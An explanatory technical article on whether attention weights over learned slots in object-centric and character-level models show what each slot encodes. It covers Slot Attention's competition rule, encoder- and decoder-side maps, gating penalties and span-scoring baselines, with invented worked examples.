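# Do attention weights over learned slots show what each slot encodes?

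## What is a slot, and what does an attention map over slots show?

A slot is one of a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) through which a neural network must pass information about its input. For example, an image model may divide a photograph into a few hundred patches, condense them into seven slots, and rebuild the photograph from those seven vectors alone. A person can't tell what a slot holds by reading its numbers, so researchers often plot the attention weights instead. These record how heavily the model weighted each patch when it filled the slot.

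An attention map plots these weights over the photograph. If the bright area for slot 4 covers a dog, slot 4 may well encode the dog, but the map alone doesn't establish that.

Models with slots usually have an *encoder*, which turns the input into vectors, and a *decoder*, which turns vectors into the output. The slots sit between them as a bottleneck. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical image version, in which the model turns N patch vectors into a much smaller number of slots, K, and the decoder has to reconstruct the patch vectors from those slots.

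The bottleneck is meant to make the model organise its input without labels. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) frames the problem as learning which parts of an image belong to the same object when nobody has marked the objects. If a model must rebuild a whole scene from a few slots, storing one object per slot is an efficient solution. *PRISM* (Wang, Han and Zhang, 2026) uses slots for another reason. Its model repairs its representation of half-hidden objects by looking up stored patterns, and the lookup is unreliable on raw patch features that mix several objects, so the model groups the features into slots first. Outside vision, researchers have trained slots on text and added compression tokens to language models to hold a shortened form of a long context.

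### How attention computes one weight

The attention in these models descends from the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined for the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It works with three kinds of vector. A *query* belongs to whatever is collecting information. Each possible source has a *key*, which the model compares with the query, and a *value*, which is what the source passes on. When a model fills its slots by attention, each slot issues a query and each input position supplies a key and a value. Stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and the whole operation is

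$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key. For a single query q, the weight on source i is

$$a_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

For vectors of a given magnitude, the dot product q · kᵢ is large when q and kᵢ point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions, d. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

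Each weight, shown as the brightness of one cell in the map, is therefore a share of the total. A weight of 0.7 means that the model multiplies value i by 0.7 before adding it to the sum. It doesn't mean that the match was good, since the other matches may just have been worse, and it gives no information about what the value contains.

Vaswani and colleagues plotted such weights for their model's attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. Many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, so the researchers suggested that attention could have the side benefit of making models more interpretable.

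### Slot Attention, step by step

The best-known way to fill slots comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. Their module takes N input vectors and returns K slots:

1. The model draws K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learned in training.
2. Learned linear maps turn every input vector into a key and a value, and every slot into a query. The model takes the dot product of every key with every query and divides by the square root of their length. The result is a table of scores, one row per input position and one column per slot.
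3. A softmax runs along each row, that is, across the slots. At each input position the weights now sum to one.
4. For each slot, the model divides its column of weights by the column's total and uses the result to take a weighted mean of the values.
5. A small recurrent network (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) takes the old slot and this mean and produces the new slot. A further small network may then adjust it.
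6. The new slots go back to step 2. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds.

Step 3 is unusual because a position that gives most of its weight to slot A has little left for slot B, which is all that "competition between slots" means. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the procedure as a learned variant of soft k-means, a standard method that groups data points around moving centres and lets a point belong partly to several groups. The learned parts matter a good deal, since the module's grouping score fell from 98.8 to 75.5 when Locatello and colleagues reduced it to something close to plain soft k-means. They tested it on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with at most six simple objects, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the true objects and 0 is chance.

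Two features of the algorithm affect how to read its maps. First, the slots start as random draws from one shared distribution, so a slot's number has no meaning. The dog may be in slot 4 on one run and slot 2 on the next. The shared distribution also allows the number of slots to change after training, and Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots and then ran it with eleven. Second, each round produces its own map, so a figure with one map per slot shows only one round. In their pictures, the first round still puts parts of several objects into one slot, and the slots settle on single objects from the second round on.

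None of the six steps is specific to objects, either. Locatello and colleagues say that the module doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, colour or region of the image, and that the training task determines which one it uses. In one of their five training runs on a dataset of simple block shapes, the module split the images into stripes.

### The same scores, two pictures

In ordinary attention the softmax in step 3 would run down each column, over the input positions. Each slot's weights would then sum to one independently of what the other slots were doing. Write Mᵢⱼ for the score between position i and slot j. Wang and colleagues set the two rules side by side in their appendix, and in this notation they are

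$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{lj}}} \qquad\qquad \text{competition: } \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The left-hand sum runs over positions and the right-hand sum over slots. Here are invented scores for three positions and two slots, with the weights that each rule gives:

| Position | Score, slot A | Score, slot B | Ordinary, A | Ordinary, B | Competition, A | Competition, B |
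| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Under the ordinary rule, the two slots look like near-duplicates because both attend mainly to position 1 and hardly at all to position 3. Under competition, the same scores split the input between them, with slot A getting positions 1 and 2 and slot B getting position 3. Position 3 is slot B's worst match of the three, and slot B gets it only because slot A matches it even less.

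This isn't only a matter of display, since the weights go on to fill the slot. After the division in step 4, position 3 supplies 58% of the weight in slot B's mean, against 9% under the ordinary rule. (The division can also change what a slot ends up containing in ways that the plotted weights hide.)

Each rule leaves out some information in the scores. Adding 5 to both scores at position 3, as if that position matched every slot very well, doesn't change the competition columns, because they depend only on the difference between the slots' scores. The ordinary columns shift towards position 3, which gets a weight of 0.67 for slot A and 0.94 for slot B. If we instead add 2 to every score of slot B, the ordinary map stays the same, but under competition slot B gets the larger share of all three positions.

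A competition map can't show that a position matters little to every slot, because the weights at each position must sum to one across slots. Locatello and colleagues chose this rule partly because it stops the model from ignoring parts of the input. As a result, a plain background usually spreads evenly over all the slots. When they trained five copies of one model from different random seeds, only one learned to put the background in its own slot. When they used the ordinary rule in their module instead, performance dropped significantly on both finding objects and predicting their properties.

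### Encoder-side and decoder-side maps

The *encoder-side map* consists of the weights that slots use to gather information from input positions. Many models use attention again when the decoder rebuilds the output. The slots, which issued the queries in the encoder, now supply the keys and values, and each output position issues a query. The *decoder-side map* consists of the weights that output positions place on the slots.

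The two maps are easy to confuse because both are tables of positions by slots in which each row sums to one. The rows are output positions for ordinary attention in the decoder and input positions for Slot Attention. Bock and colleagues compute both maps in one model, averaging the decoder-side weights over the attention heads, and point out that either map can be used to segment the image by assigning each patch to the slot with the largest weight.

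But one map describes how the slots were filled and the other how the decoder used them, and the two need not agree. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, writes that ideally each would be the transpose of the other, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To bring them closer, Akan and Yemez (2025), in *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation*, add a term to the training objective that penalises disagreement between them. The term was meant to improve segmentation, so its use doesn't show how much the maps differ without it, but it does mean that a reader can't treat one map as a substitute for the other.

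Some decoders don't use attention to read the slots. The one in Locatello and colleagues' object-discovery model decodes each slot separately into a full-size image and a transparency mask (an alpha mask), which sets how much that image contributes at each pixel. These masks look just like attention maps in a figure, but Locatello and colleagues warn that their headline segmentation scores come from the masks and not from the attention weights. The two can visibly differ. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports that the attention weights in its model often focus on small regions inside an object, while the alpha masks tend to cover the whole object. Apparently, the decoder can reconstruct a whole object from a slot that attended mainly to part of it.

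### Three claims a reader may draw from a map

"Slot 4 encodes the dog" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the information in slot 4 came from the patches where the dog is, or that the slot's vector contains information about the dog, such as its colour or position. It can also mean that the dog in the model's output depends on slot 4, so altering the slot would change or remove the dog.

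An encoder-side map is direct evidence for the first claim, if it uses the right normalisation and comes from the right round, but only indirect evidence for the second. The weights show where the values came from, but the model then averages those values and passes them through a recurrent network to produce the slot vector. The usual direct test of the second claim is a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen slot vectors to see what it can predict from them. The third claim is causal, so testing it requires removing or changing the slot and observing the output. A decoder-side map bears on this claim more closely than an encoder-side map does, but it also only records weights and doesn't show what happens when the slot is changed.

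Akan's thesis has all three kinds of evidence for one image model, SlotAdapt, and the first two partly disagree. On synthetic scenes with up to 23 objects, SlotAdapt's segmentation masks matched the true objects better than those of an earlier model, Latent Slot Diffusion, with an average overlap score of 43.4 against 39.0. Akan then trained a small network to predict each object's properties from its slot. SlotAdapt's slots did slightly better on the object's category and position, but worse on its three-dimensional bounding box, with an error of 3.75 against 2.94, even though SlotAdapt had the better masks. For the third kind of evidence, Akan edits the slots of real photographs, for instance to remove a stop sign or replace a person with a cow, and shows the regenerated pictures.

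Locatello and colleagues recommend plotting the attention masks to see how the input features are distributed across slots. They write that more work is needed to determine whether the attention weights help explain the network's predictions.

### Faithful and plausible

Research on explaining language models has terms for the difference between a map that looks right and one that is right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be either without the other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps this distinction and counts attention weights among the techniques for highlighting the parts of an input that matter to a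 prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the decision, and that claim needs testing. People can't test it by looking at the map, since anyone who could see what the model was doing wouldn't need the explanation. To show how misleading looking can be, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but none of the highlights reflect how the model decided.

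The same reasoning applies to a slot map that fits a dog's outline. The fit makes the map plausible. Scoring the map against hand-drawn outlines measures that fit and is a proper test of segmentation, but the outlines don't come from the model's computation.

Some recent evidence suggests that an explanation's faithfulness to the model is only loosely connected to its plausibility to people. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested explanations that rank the words of a text by importance. It kept only the top fifth of the words and checked whether the model's prediction survived better than it did with the same number of randomly chosen words. For three language models, on a task where people had marked the words that justify the answer, the correlation between passing this test and agreeing with the human marks was below 0.04 in absolute value. The explanations were maps over words, not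 slots. The test results also depended on how the other words were removed, in one case changing by 44 percentage points. This variation is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and a method may be faithful enough on one task or kind of input but fail on another.

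## What did attention maps show when slots were trained on text?

A slot map is harder to check for text than for a photograph, where objects have visible outlines. Single characters carry almost no meaning, and the units that do, such as stems and endings, have no marked boundaries within a word. In *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Dynamic Capacity Slot Attention*, Behjati and Henderson (2021) trained a slot model on character sequences to find out whether the slots would learn to represent such units without labels. They plotted the decoder's attention over the slots to see what the slots had learned.

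This paper is probably the clearest example of using an attention map to work out what each slot encodes. It is also an early one, with a first version in 2021 and a journal version in 2023.

### From characters to slots and back

The model, Dynamic Capacity Slot Attention, is built like an image slot model but uses characters in place of patches. Gates switch off unneeded slots. The decoder then reconstructs the text one character at a time, attending to the remaining slots.

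The original module draws every slot from one shared distribution. Behjati and Henderson instead gave each slot its own learned starting mean, which worked better for them on text. In images, when Locatello and colleagues learned separate starting parameters for each slot, performance rose slightly on predicting object properties from labels but fell on finding objects without labels.

When each slot has its own starting value, slot 12 is the same slot in every sentence. It can therefore specialise, and it makes sense to average its attention over many sentences.

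### How a gate closes a slot

*Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024), which describes an image model that learns how many slots to keep, observes that without a penalty for keeping slots, the model tends to keep them all, because more slots generally improve the reconstruction. With text, a model that had enough slots and no such penalty could put a character or two in each slot, without having to find the larger units that the slots are meant to capture.

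Behjati and Henderson therefore used a gating layer called L0Drop. It comes from Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, who built it to shorten what the encoder of a translation or summarisation model passes to its decoder. The layer multiplies each vector xᵢ (here, each slot) by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model computes a score for each vector with a learned weight vector w, and this score sets how likely the gate is to open:

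$$\log\alpha_i = x_i\cdot w$$

During training the gate is random. The model draws a number sᵢ between 0 and 1 from a distribution that works like a smoothed coin flip, where a larger αᵢ makes values near 1 more likely and a setting β controls how closely the values crowd towards the two ends. It then stretches the number slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips off whatever falls outside:

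$$g_i=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ s_i(1+2\varepsilon)-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The stretching and clipping allow the gate to be exactly 0, which an ordinary softmax weight never is. A closed gate removes the vector completely. The probability of this has a simple formula, with σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(g_i=0)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}-\log\alpha_i\right)$$

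Adding up the probabilities that each gate is open gives the expected number of open gates. This is the L0 penalty, after the "L0 norm", which counts the non-zero entries in a list. The training loss combines it with the usual cost of predicting the output Y from the input X:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{g}\bigl[-\log p(Y\mid X,g)\bigr]+\lambda\sum_i\bigl(1-p(g_i=0)\bigr)$$

In a model that rebuilds its input, Y is the same text as X. The number λ sets the price of an open gate.

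For example, suppose β = 2/3, ε = 0.1, and three slots have log α values of 3, 0 and −3. Their gates close with probabilities of about 1%, 17% and 80%, so the expected number of open slots, which the penalty measures, is about two. After training, the model stops drawing random numbers and sets each gate to a fixed estimate, σ(log α) stretched and clipped in the same way. The three gates are then exactly 1, 0.5 and 0.

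Zhang and colleagues could prune about 40% of the encoder's vectors in translation and summarisation with only a small loss of quality. The vectors for function words and punctuation were pruned most often. Their model can route some of the information about a pruned word through the vectors it keeps, so a surviving vector may hold more than its own word. The same should apply to slots, since closing one slot leaves the others to carry its characters.

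Behjati and Henderson report that the gates were necessary for good units. As the L0Drop ratio increased, fewer slots stayed active, and the remaining slots specialised more in unbroken, meaningful stretches of text.

Researchers choose how strongly to push a model to compress its input, and that choice partly determines the size of the units on its attention map. In *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023) trained a character model without slots, whose upper layers drop vectors under a similar kind of pressure. When they increased the pressure, the model grouped the characters into fewer vectors, until one vector held the whole sentence. A map with word-sized bands may therefore show only that someone found the setting that produces them.

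Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) later criticised penalising slots in this way. In *QASA*, they point out that reconstruction favours more slots while the penalty favours fewer. They think this conflict partly explains why image models that adapt their number of slots perform well below strong models with a fixed number. Their own model selects slots by a separate rule and leaves the count out of the loss. Their evidence comes from images, so it doesn't show that the character model had the same problem.

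### Why the decoder has to be weak

A decoder that writes one character at a time can use the preceding characters as well as the slots. After "the red hou", a capable decoder can predict "se" without using any slot, so training does little to make the slots store those letters.

The usual remedy is to make the decoder small. In *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions*, Behjati and Henderson (2025) trained slots on captions with a one-layer decoder that has one attention head for the text so far and one for the slots. They explain that a shallow decoder has to rely on the slots, so the encoder has to fill them well. Behjati, Fehr and Henderson gave their 2023 model a six-layer encoder but only a two-layer decoder for the same reason.

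Using a single head also makes the attention map easier to read, because there are no other heads to average with it. But even a weak decoder receives some of the preceding text. If it attends to slot 5 while writing the "s" and "e" of "house", it may still have predicted those letters largely from "hou".

### What the maps looked like

The published maps are decoder-side maps, so each row belongs to a character that the decoder writes. Here is an invented example for the word "walking" with three open slots:

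| Character written | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| l | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| k | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| i | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| n | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| g | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In the attention map, slot 1 has high weights over "walk" and slot 2 has high weights over "ing". A reader might conclude that slot 1 encodes the stem and slot 2 the ending.

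Behjati and Henderson found that their maps were sparse in both directions. At each step the decoder attended to only a few slots, and it attended to each slot while writing only a few characters. They had put no sparsity constraint on the decoder's attention weights, so the decoder could have spread its attention over every open slot and didn't. (The gates do impose sparsity of another kind, because a closed slot leaves an empty column. Only the pattern among the open slots emerged freely.)

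The bands also covered neighbouring characters. Behjati and Henderson plotted the maps over the course of training and took the bands as evidence that the slots were converging on meaningful segments. They also trained probes on the model's vectors.

### Why neighbouring characters share a slot

Slot Attention has no built-in preference for grouping adjacent characters. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the input vectors leaves the resulting slots unchanged, provided the starting slots are the same. Adjacency can therefore affect the slots only through the position and context information already in the vectors. When a slot attends to an unbroken band of characters, that pattern is a result of training.

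Behjati and Henderson explain this by compression. The most strongly correlated characters in a string are usually neighbours, so the model compresses the string best by putting them in the same slot. If "k" makes the next letters easier to predict, one vector can encode the whole group with less capacity than two vectors that each encode part of it.

Work on a very different model, one without slots, provides independent evidence that text has the local structure the explanation depends on. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that reads raw bytes, which in English text are mostly single characters. A small separate model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and the main model starts a new group of bytes wherever the uncertainty is high. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the first bytes of a word are typically the hardest to predict,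 while most word endings are easy. In their example, the first letter of the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?" is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is comparatively easy.

The explanation accounts for bands but not for where they should end, since letters within a stem correlate and so do words within a stock phrase. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested how much the learned units can vary. They took two kinds of language model that learn their own text units during training and compared the units with morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in 18 languages. The subword segmental language model scored between about 0.26 for Telugu and 0.65 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. H-Net, the model from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*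 (2025), learns where to cut a stream of bytes and scored below 0.1 in every language.

H-Net scored low partly because its design allows units to span several words, which the other model's does not. Still, both models learned their units while learning to predict text, and only the other model's units came close to morphemes.

Longer training didn't always help. In English, the segmental model split "reaping" into "rea" and "ping" at step 2,200, but correctly into "reap" and "ing" by step 2,950. For one Tamil word, the model found the correct split at step 450 but had replaced it with a wrong one by step 7,150. Vemula and Krishnamurthy take this to mean that dropping the morphemes helped the model. These units didn't come from slots, but they show that learning to model text efficiently can lead a model away from meaningful units as well as towards them.

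### The same slots in the same places

Behjati and Henderson noticed that the attention maps looked alike across different sentences. They suspected that the slots had become tied to positions in the text. To check, they averaged the maps over the whole test set and found a strong correlation between slots and character positions.

A clear pattern in the average attention map means that each slot mostly attends to its own stretch of the line, whatever characters are there. If slots responded only to content, a slot that attended to "ing" in one sentence would attend to it wherever it appeared in the next, and the average over many sentences would be a blur. The claim "slot 2 encodes the ending" can therefore be true of one sentence at most.

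A purely positional model could even produce the impressive maps by luck. Suppose that each slot always takes four characters. The text "the reading" then splits into "the " (with its space), "read" and "ing", so a researcher who happened to plot only this example would see a stem and an ending, as if the model had learned them. But "a reading" splits into "a re", "adin" and "g".

The averaged map doesn't prove that each slot covered the same positions in every sentence. A slot could stay in roughly one region but shift its edges to fit the words there, and averaging would hide shifts of a character or two in different directions because they cancel out. Looking at where the edges fall in individual sentences would separate the two possibilities, for example by adding a word at the start and checking whether the bands move with the text.

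Behjati and Henderson examined a sample of individual attention maps from their later caption model and found that a given slot tended to cover similar positions in every caption, but the boundaries between slots varied. Position seems to determine roughly which part of the text each slot covers, while content seems to have some influence on the exact boundaries.

Something similar happens in images when slots have their own learned starting vectors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) describes a detector in which each slot predicts one box around an object. Across a validation set, each slot specialised in several image areas and box sizes, which differed between slots, but the slots didn't specialise strongly in kinds of object. When the researchers built an image with 24 giraffes, the detector found them all, although no training image had more than 13. So a slot can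 specialise in an area and still detect whatever object is there, which means a reader can't tell from the area what the slot will hold.

### From bands to boundaries

The character model produces weights, from which a reader has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. In the invented table above, "k" gets 0.55 from slot 1 and 0.42 from slot 2. A reader who knows English puts it with "wal". Assigning each character to the slot with the largest weight gives the same result here, but a small change in the weights would split the word into "wal" and "king". Bands that look clear can therefore give poor boundaries, especially where they fade into each other.

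Behjati and colleagues tried such a rule on their 2023 model, and it worked fairly well. This model has no slots, so the maps show how characters attend to the vectors that remain in the encoder's last layer, which are about 35% of the vectors on average. The rule assigns each character to the vector with the largest weight and groups consecutive characters with the same vector into a segment. Hungarian matching then pairs segments with words one to one, and each pair's score depends on the longest string of characters that the segment and word share.

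The model reached an F1 score of 78.86%, against 64.52% for an ordinary Transformer trained to rebuild noisy text equally well. F1 combines precision, the share of the segment that lies in the word, with recall, the share of the word that the segment covers. The gain came entirely from recall, which rose from 56.51% to 79.02%. The ordinary Transformer had higher precision, 95.51% against 85.23%, because its segments were mostly one or two characters long, and a single letter inside a word has perfect precision. The high precision of short segments also explains how a model with no visible word structure could score 64.52%. Whole words are also easier to find than stems and endings, because the input includes the spaces between words.

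Behjati and Henderson compared the caption model's slots with phrases that people had marked as describing something in the picture. In this model, the slots competed for word pieces, and the maps came from the encoder side. Unbroken spans emerged again, though no constraint required them. The researchers assigned each word piece to the slot with the largest weight, then scored the overlap between matched spans and phrases. The trained model scored 76.42 out of 100, compared with 42.15 for an untrained copy and 52.77 for k-means clustering applied to the vectors of a similar model without slots.

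The score of 76.42 is for a model with four slots. The score was 53.12 with two slots, 63.93 with eight, and 52.54 with sixteen. Behjati and Henderson conclude that the number of slots has to be tuned for each dataset and task. Like the penalty in the character model, this number helps determine how long the spans are.

They also trained the caption model without the reconstruction loss, leaving only the task of matching captions with pictures. The attention map became uniform, with no distinct spans, and its overlap with human phrases fell to 40.80, slightly below the untrained model. The model could still choose the picture that fits a sentence when the wrong picture differed in subject, verb or object. It scored 76.9% on this test, against 76.0% for the model trained with the reconstruction loss. It did worse at spotting a wrong noun in a caption, scoring 78.66% against 81.68%. Its slots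 evidently held a good deal of information about the text, none of which was visible in the attention map.

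## Do sparse weights and contiguous spans show that a slot encodes a meaningful unit?

Sparse weights and contiguous spans do not by themselves show that a slot encodes a meaningful unit. Sparse weights mean that the decoder uses few slots for each character, and a contiguous span means that neighbouring characters share a slot. The text model's maps had both patterns. But a model can produce them because of how it handles position, because its training objective rewards them, or because neighbouring letters are predictable from each other whether or not they form a unit. The patterns are evidence of meaningful units only if they go beyond what those causes would produce.

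### How many slots does a character use?

"Sparse" is vague until someone puts a number on it. The usual choice is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For one row of a map, with weights a₁ to a_K on K slots, the entropy H and the effective number of slots are

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j\ln a_j \qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H}$$

If one slot has all the weight, H is 0 and the effective number is 1. If K slots share the weight equally, the effective number is K. For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the three terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, so H is about 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5.

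In the invented map for "walking" from the previous section, the row for "w" has an effective number of 1.4, and the row for "k" has 2.2. The number rises where the first band fades into the second.

The same formula works for a column once its weights are divided by their total. In that map, slot 1 covers an effective 4.6 of the seven characters, which fits a reader's impression that it holds "walk" and a little more.

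A low effective number in every row doesn't guarantee a useful map. If all seven letters put 0.98 of their weight on slot 1, each row has an effective number of about 1.1, which is sparse, but the letters aren't divided among the slots. Averaging the rows before computing the entropy reveals this, because the averaged row still gives 1.1 in the collapsed map, compared with 2.3 in the "walking" map. The number of open slots also matters, since an effective number of 2 is sparse with sixteen open slots but means completely even weights with two.

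Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the letters. A slot that attends equally to letters 1, 2 and 3 gets the same score as one that attends equally to letters 1, 4 and 7. Measuring contiguity requires a different measure, such as the number of separate runs each slot covers.

### What else produces spans

At least four things can put neighbouring characters in the same slot without the slot encoding a meaningful unit. Each suggests its own baseline:

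| Possible cause | How it produces spans | Useful baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local correlation in the text | Neighbouring letters predict each other, so storing them together saves capacity | Shuffled text, then equal-length chunks |
| Slots that start from their own learned values | Each slot can settle on one stretch of the line | A model trained on shuffled text |
| Positional queries in the decoder | Neighbouring output positions issue similar queries and so get similar weights | An untrained model |
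| A fixed stride | The model cuts the text at regular intervals | Equal-length chunks |

For the shuffled-text baseline, a researcher shuffles the characters of each text separately and trains another model on the result. Neighbouring characters no longer help predict each other, so any bands that still appear must come from position. If the bands disappear, the original model needed the correlations in real text to form them.

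A more revealing variation would apply the same shuffle to texts of equal length, so that letters that were neighbours end up far apart but still predict each other. If slots group characters by correlation, they should cover scattered characters that form bands again when the researcher undoes the shuffle. If they group by position, they should cover bands in the shuffled text.

Neither version separates correlation from meaning. For example, the letters "t" and "h" are strongly correlated in English, but "th" has no meaning. To find out whether the spans are words or stems, one has to compare their boundaries with boundaries placed by a rule that doesn't depend on the text.

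An untrained model shows how much of a pattern comes from the architecture and the data alone, which can be a lot. For example, the untrained copy of the caption model scored more than half as high as the trained model on overlap with human phrases.

Training a language model sometimes adds hardly anything to the interpretability scores of its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's internal vectors as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model described each feature in words, and the researchers tested whether the description picked out the right tokens (the word pieces that the model reads).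 In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token received fresh noise every time it occurred.

The trained models and the random copies did differ in the entropy of each feature's activity over distinct tokens. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, which would fit features that respond to something more abstract than a particular word. In the random copies it tended to stay low, because the features responded to only one token or a handful. The more concentrated features therefore came from the random copies. These features aren't slots, and low entropy over tokens isn't the same as a sparse row in a slot map, but the result is a good reason not to treat concentration as a sign of learning.

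In images, the counterpart of equal-length chunks is a division into regular blocks. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) includes a baseline that divides every picture this way, regardless of content. On two sets of realistic rendered scenes, Slot Attention scored about as well as this baseline. The paper describes block-shaped masks as a common, well-known failure of Slot Attention. Each block is contiguous, and its weights may be perfectly sparse.

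### How a score for spans can flatter a model

The 2023 character model matched words better than an ordinary Transformer did, though its units were retained vectors and not slots in the strict sense. Doing this kind of scoring by hand is worthwhile because it shows how well a rule with no learning can do.

Take "the red fox" and cut it every four characters. The chunks are "the ", "red " and "fox", where the first two include a space. (With a real map, the chunks would be the runs of characters that share a strongest vector.) Now pair each chunk with a word so that the pairs share as many characters as possible, counting only the longest unbroken string in common. Each pair shares three characters, or nine in total. The chunks contain eleven characters, so precision is 9/11, or 0.82. The words contain nine, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

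$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.82\times 1}{0.82+1}\approx 0.90$$

Cutting the sentence every four characters would have scored 0.90, but its three-letter words suit that rule. "A red fox" splits into "a re", "d fo" and "x", and the best pairing shares only four characters, so F1 drops to 0.50. The rule can still do well on sentences with words of other lengths. "My brother sold his old car" becomes "my b", "roth", "er s", "old ", "his ", "old " and "car". There are seven chunks for six words, so "er s" stays unmatched. The six matched pairs share 18 characters, with 23 in the matched chunks and 22 in the words, and F1 is 0.80.

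These numbers come from three invented sentences, and pooling the characters is only one way of averaging over pairs, so they don't establish how equal chunks would score on the study's own test set. They do show that the ordinary Transformer, with its very short segments, isn't a sufficient baseline. A fairer baseline would cut the text at regular intervals into segments with the same average length as the trained model's.

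Some researchers score the boundaries instead of the segments, usually with some tolerance for near misses. Tolerance is reasonable when the exact boundary is debatable, but it also raises the scores of boundaries placed at regular intervals regardless of the input. *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* (2016) reports an extreme case from speech, where a boundary commonly counts as correct if it falls within 20 milliseconds of a true one. Proposing a boundary every 5 milliseconds gave 58% precision and 91% recall, for an F-score of 70%.

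*When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) reports the same problem in dividing conversations into topics. Its tolerant score accepts a boundary that is off by one message. Evenly spaced boundaries, with a spacing chosen for each dataset, scored between 0.61 and 0.64 on three datasets. On one of them the spacing was two messages, so every true boundary was within one message of a proposed one.

A strict score can separate methods that a tolerant score can't. On the TIAGE dataset of conversations, Coen gave an evenly spaced baseline the correct number of boundaries for each conversation and compared it with TextTiling, an established method that looks for changes in the text itself:

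| Method | Tolerant F1 | Strict F1 | Boundaries proposed per true boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spaced | 0.633 | 0.276 | 1.00 |
| TextTiling | 0.628 | 0.434 | 1.84 |

Looking at the text doesn't appear to improve the tolerant score, but it improves the strict score considerably, even though TextTiling proposes nearly twice as many boundaries as it should. Coen also found that moving the threshold for accepting a boundary changed the tolerant score more than switching to another method did. In slot models, the number of slots and the penalty on open gates may act like this threshold, since both affect the number of spans. A comparison between two models is hard to interpret unless their spans have similar lengths.

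Besides checking whether learned spans beat equal-length spans on overlap, we can test whether units of varying length help the model do its job. Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling*, trained character-level language models whose middle layers work on a shortened text. Some models averaged the vectors of equal-length groups of characters, while others used groups of varying length. On three English datasets, the models predicted text better when groups ended at spaces, or at boundaries learned from a tokenizer (a program that splits text into common word pieces), than when groups were equal in length. So real text does contain units that variable spans can capture. However, models that learned boundaries only from predicting text generally did worse than those that used spaces or the tokenizer.

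### Spans that the objective rewards

The spans discussed so far were a by-product of training. Researchers can also design the attention rule to favor sparse or contiguous weights, and then finding such weights on the attention map is much weaker evidence that a slot encodes a meaningful unit.

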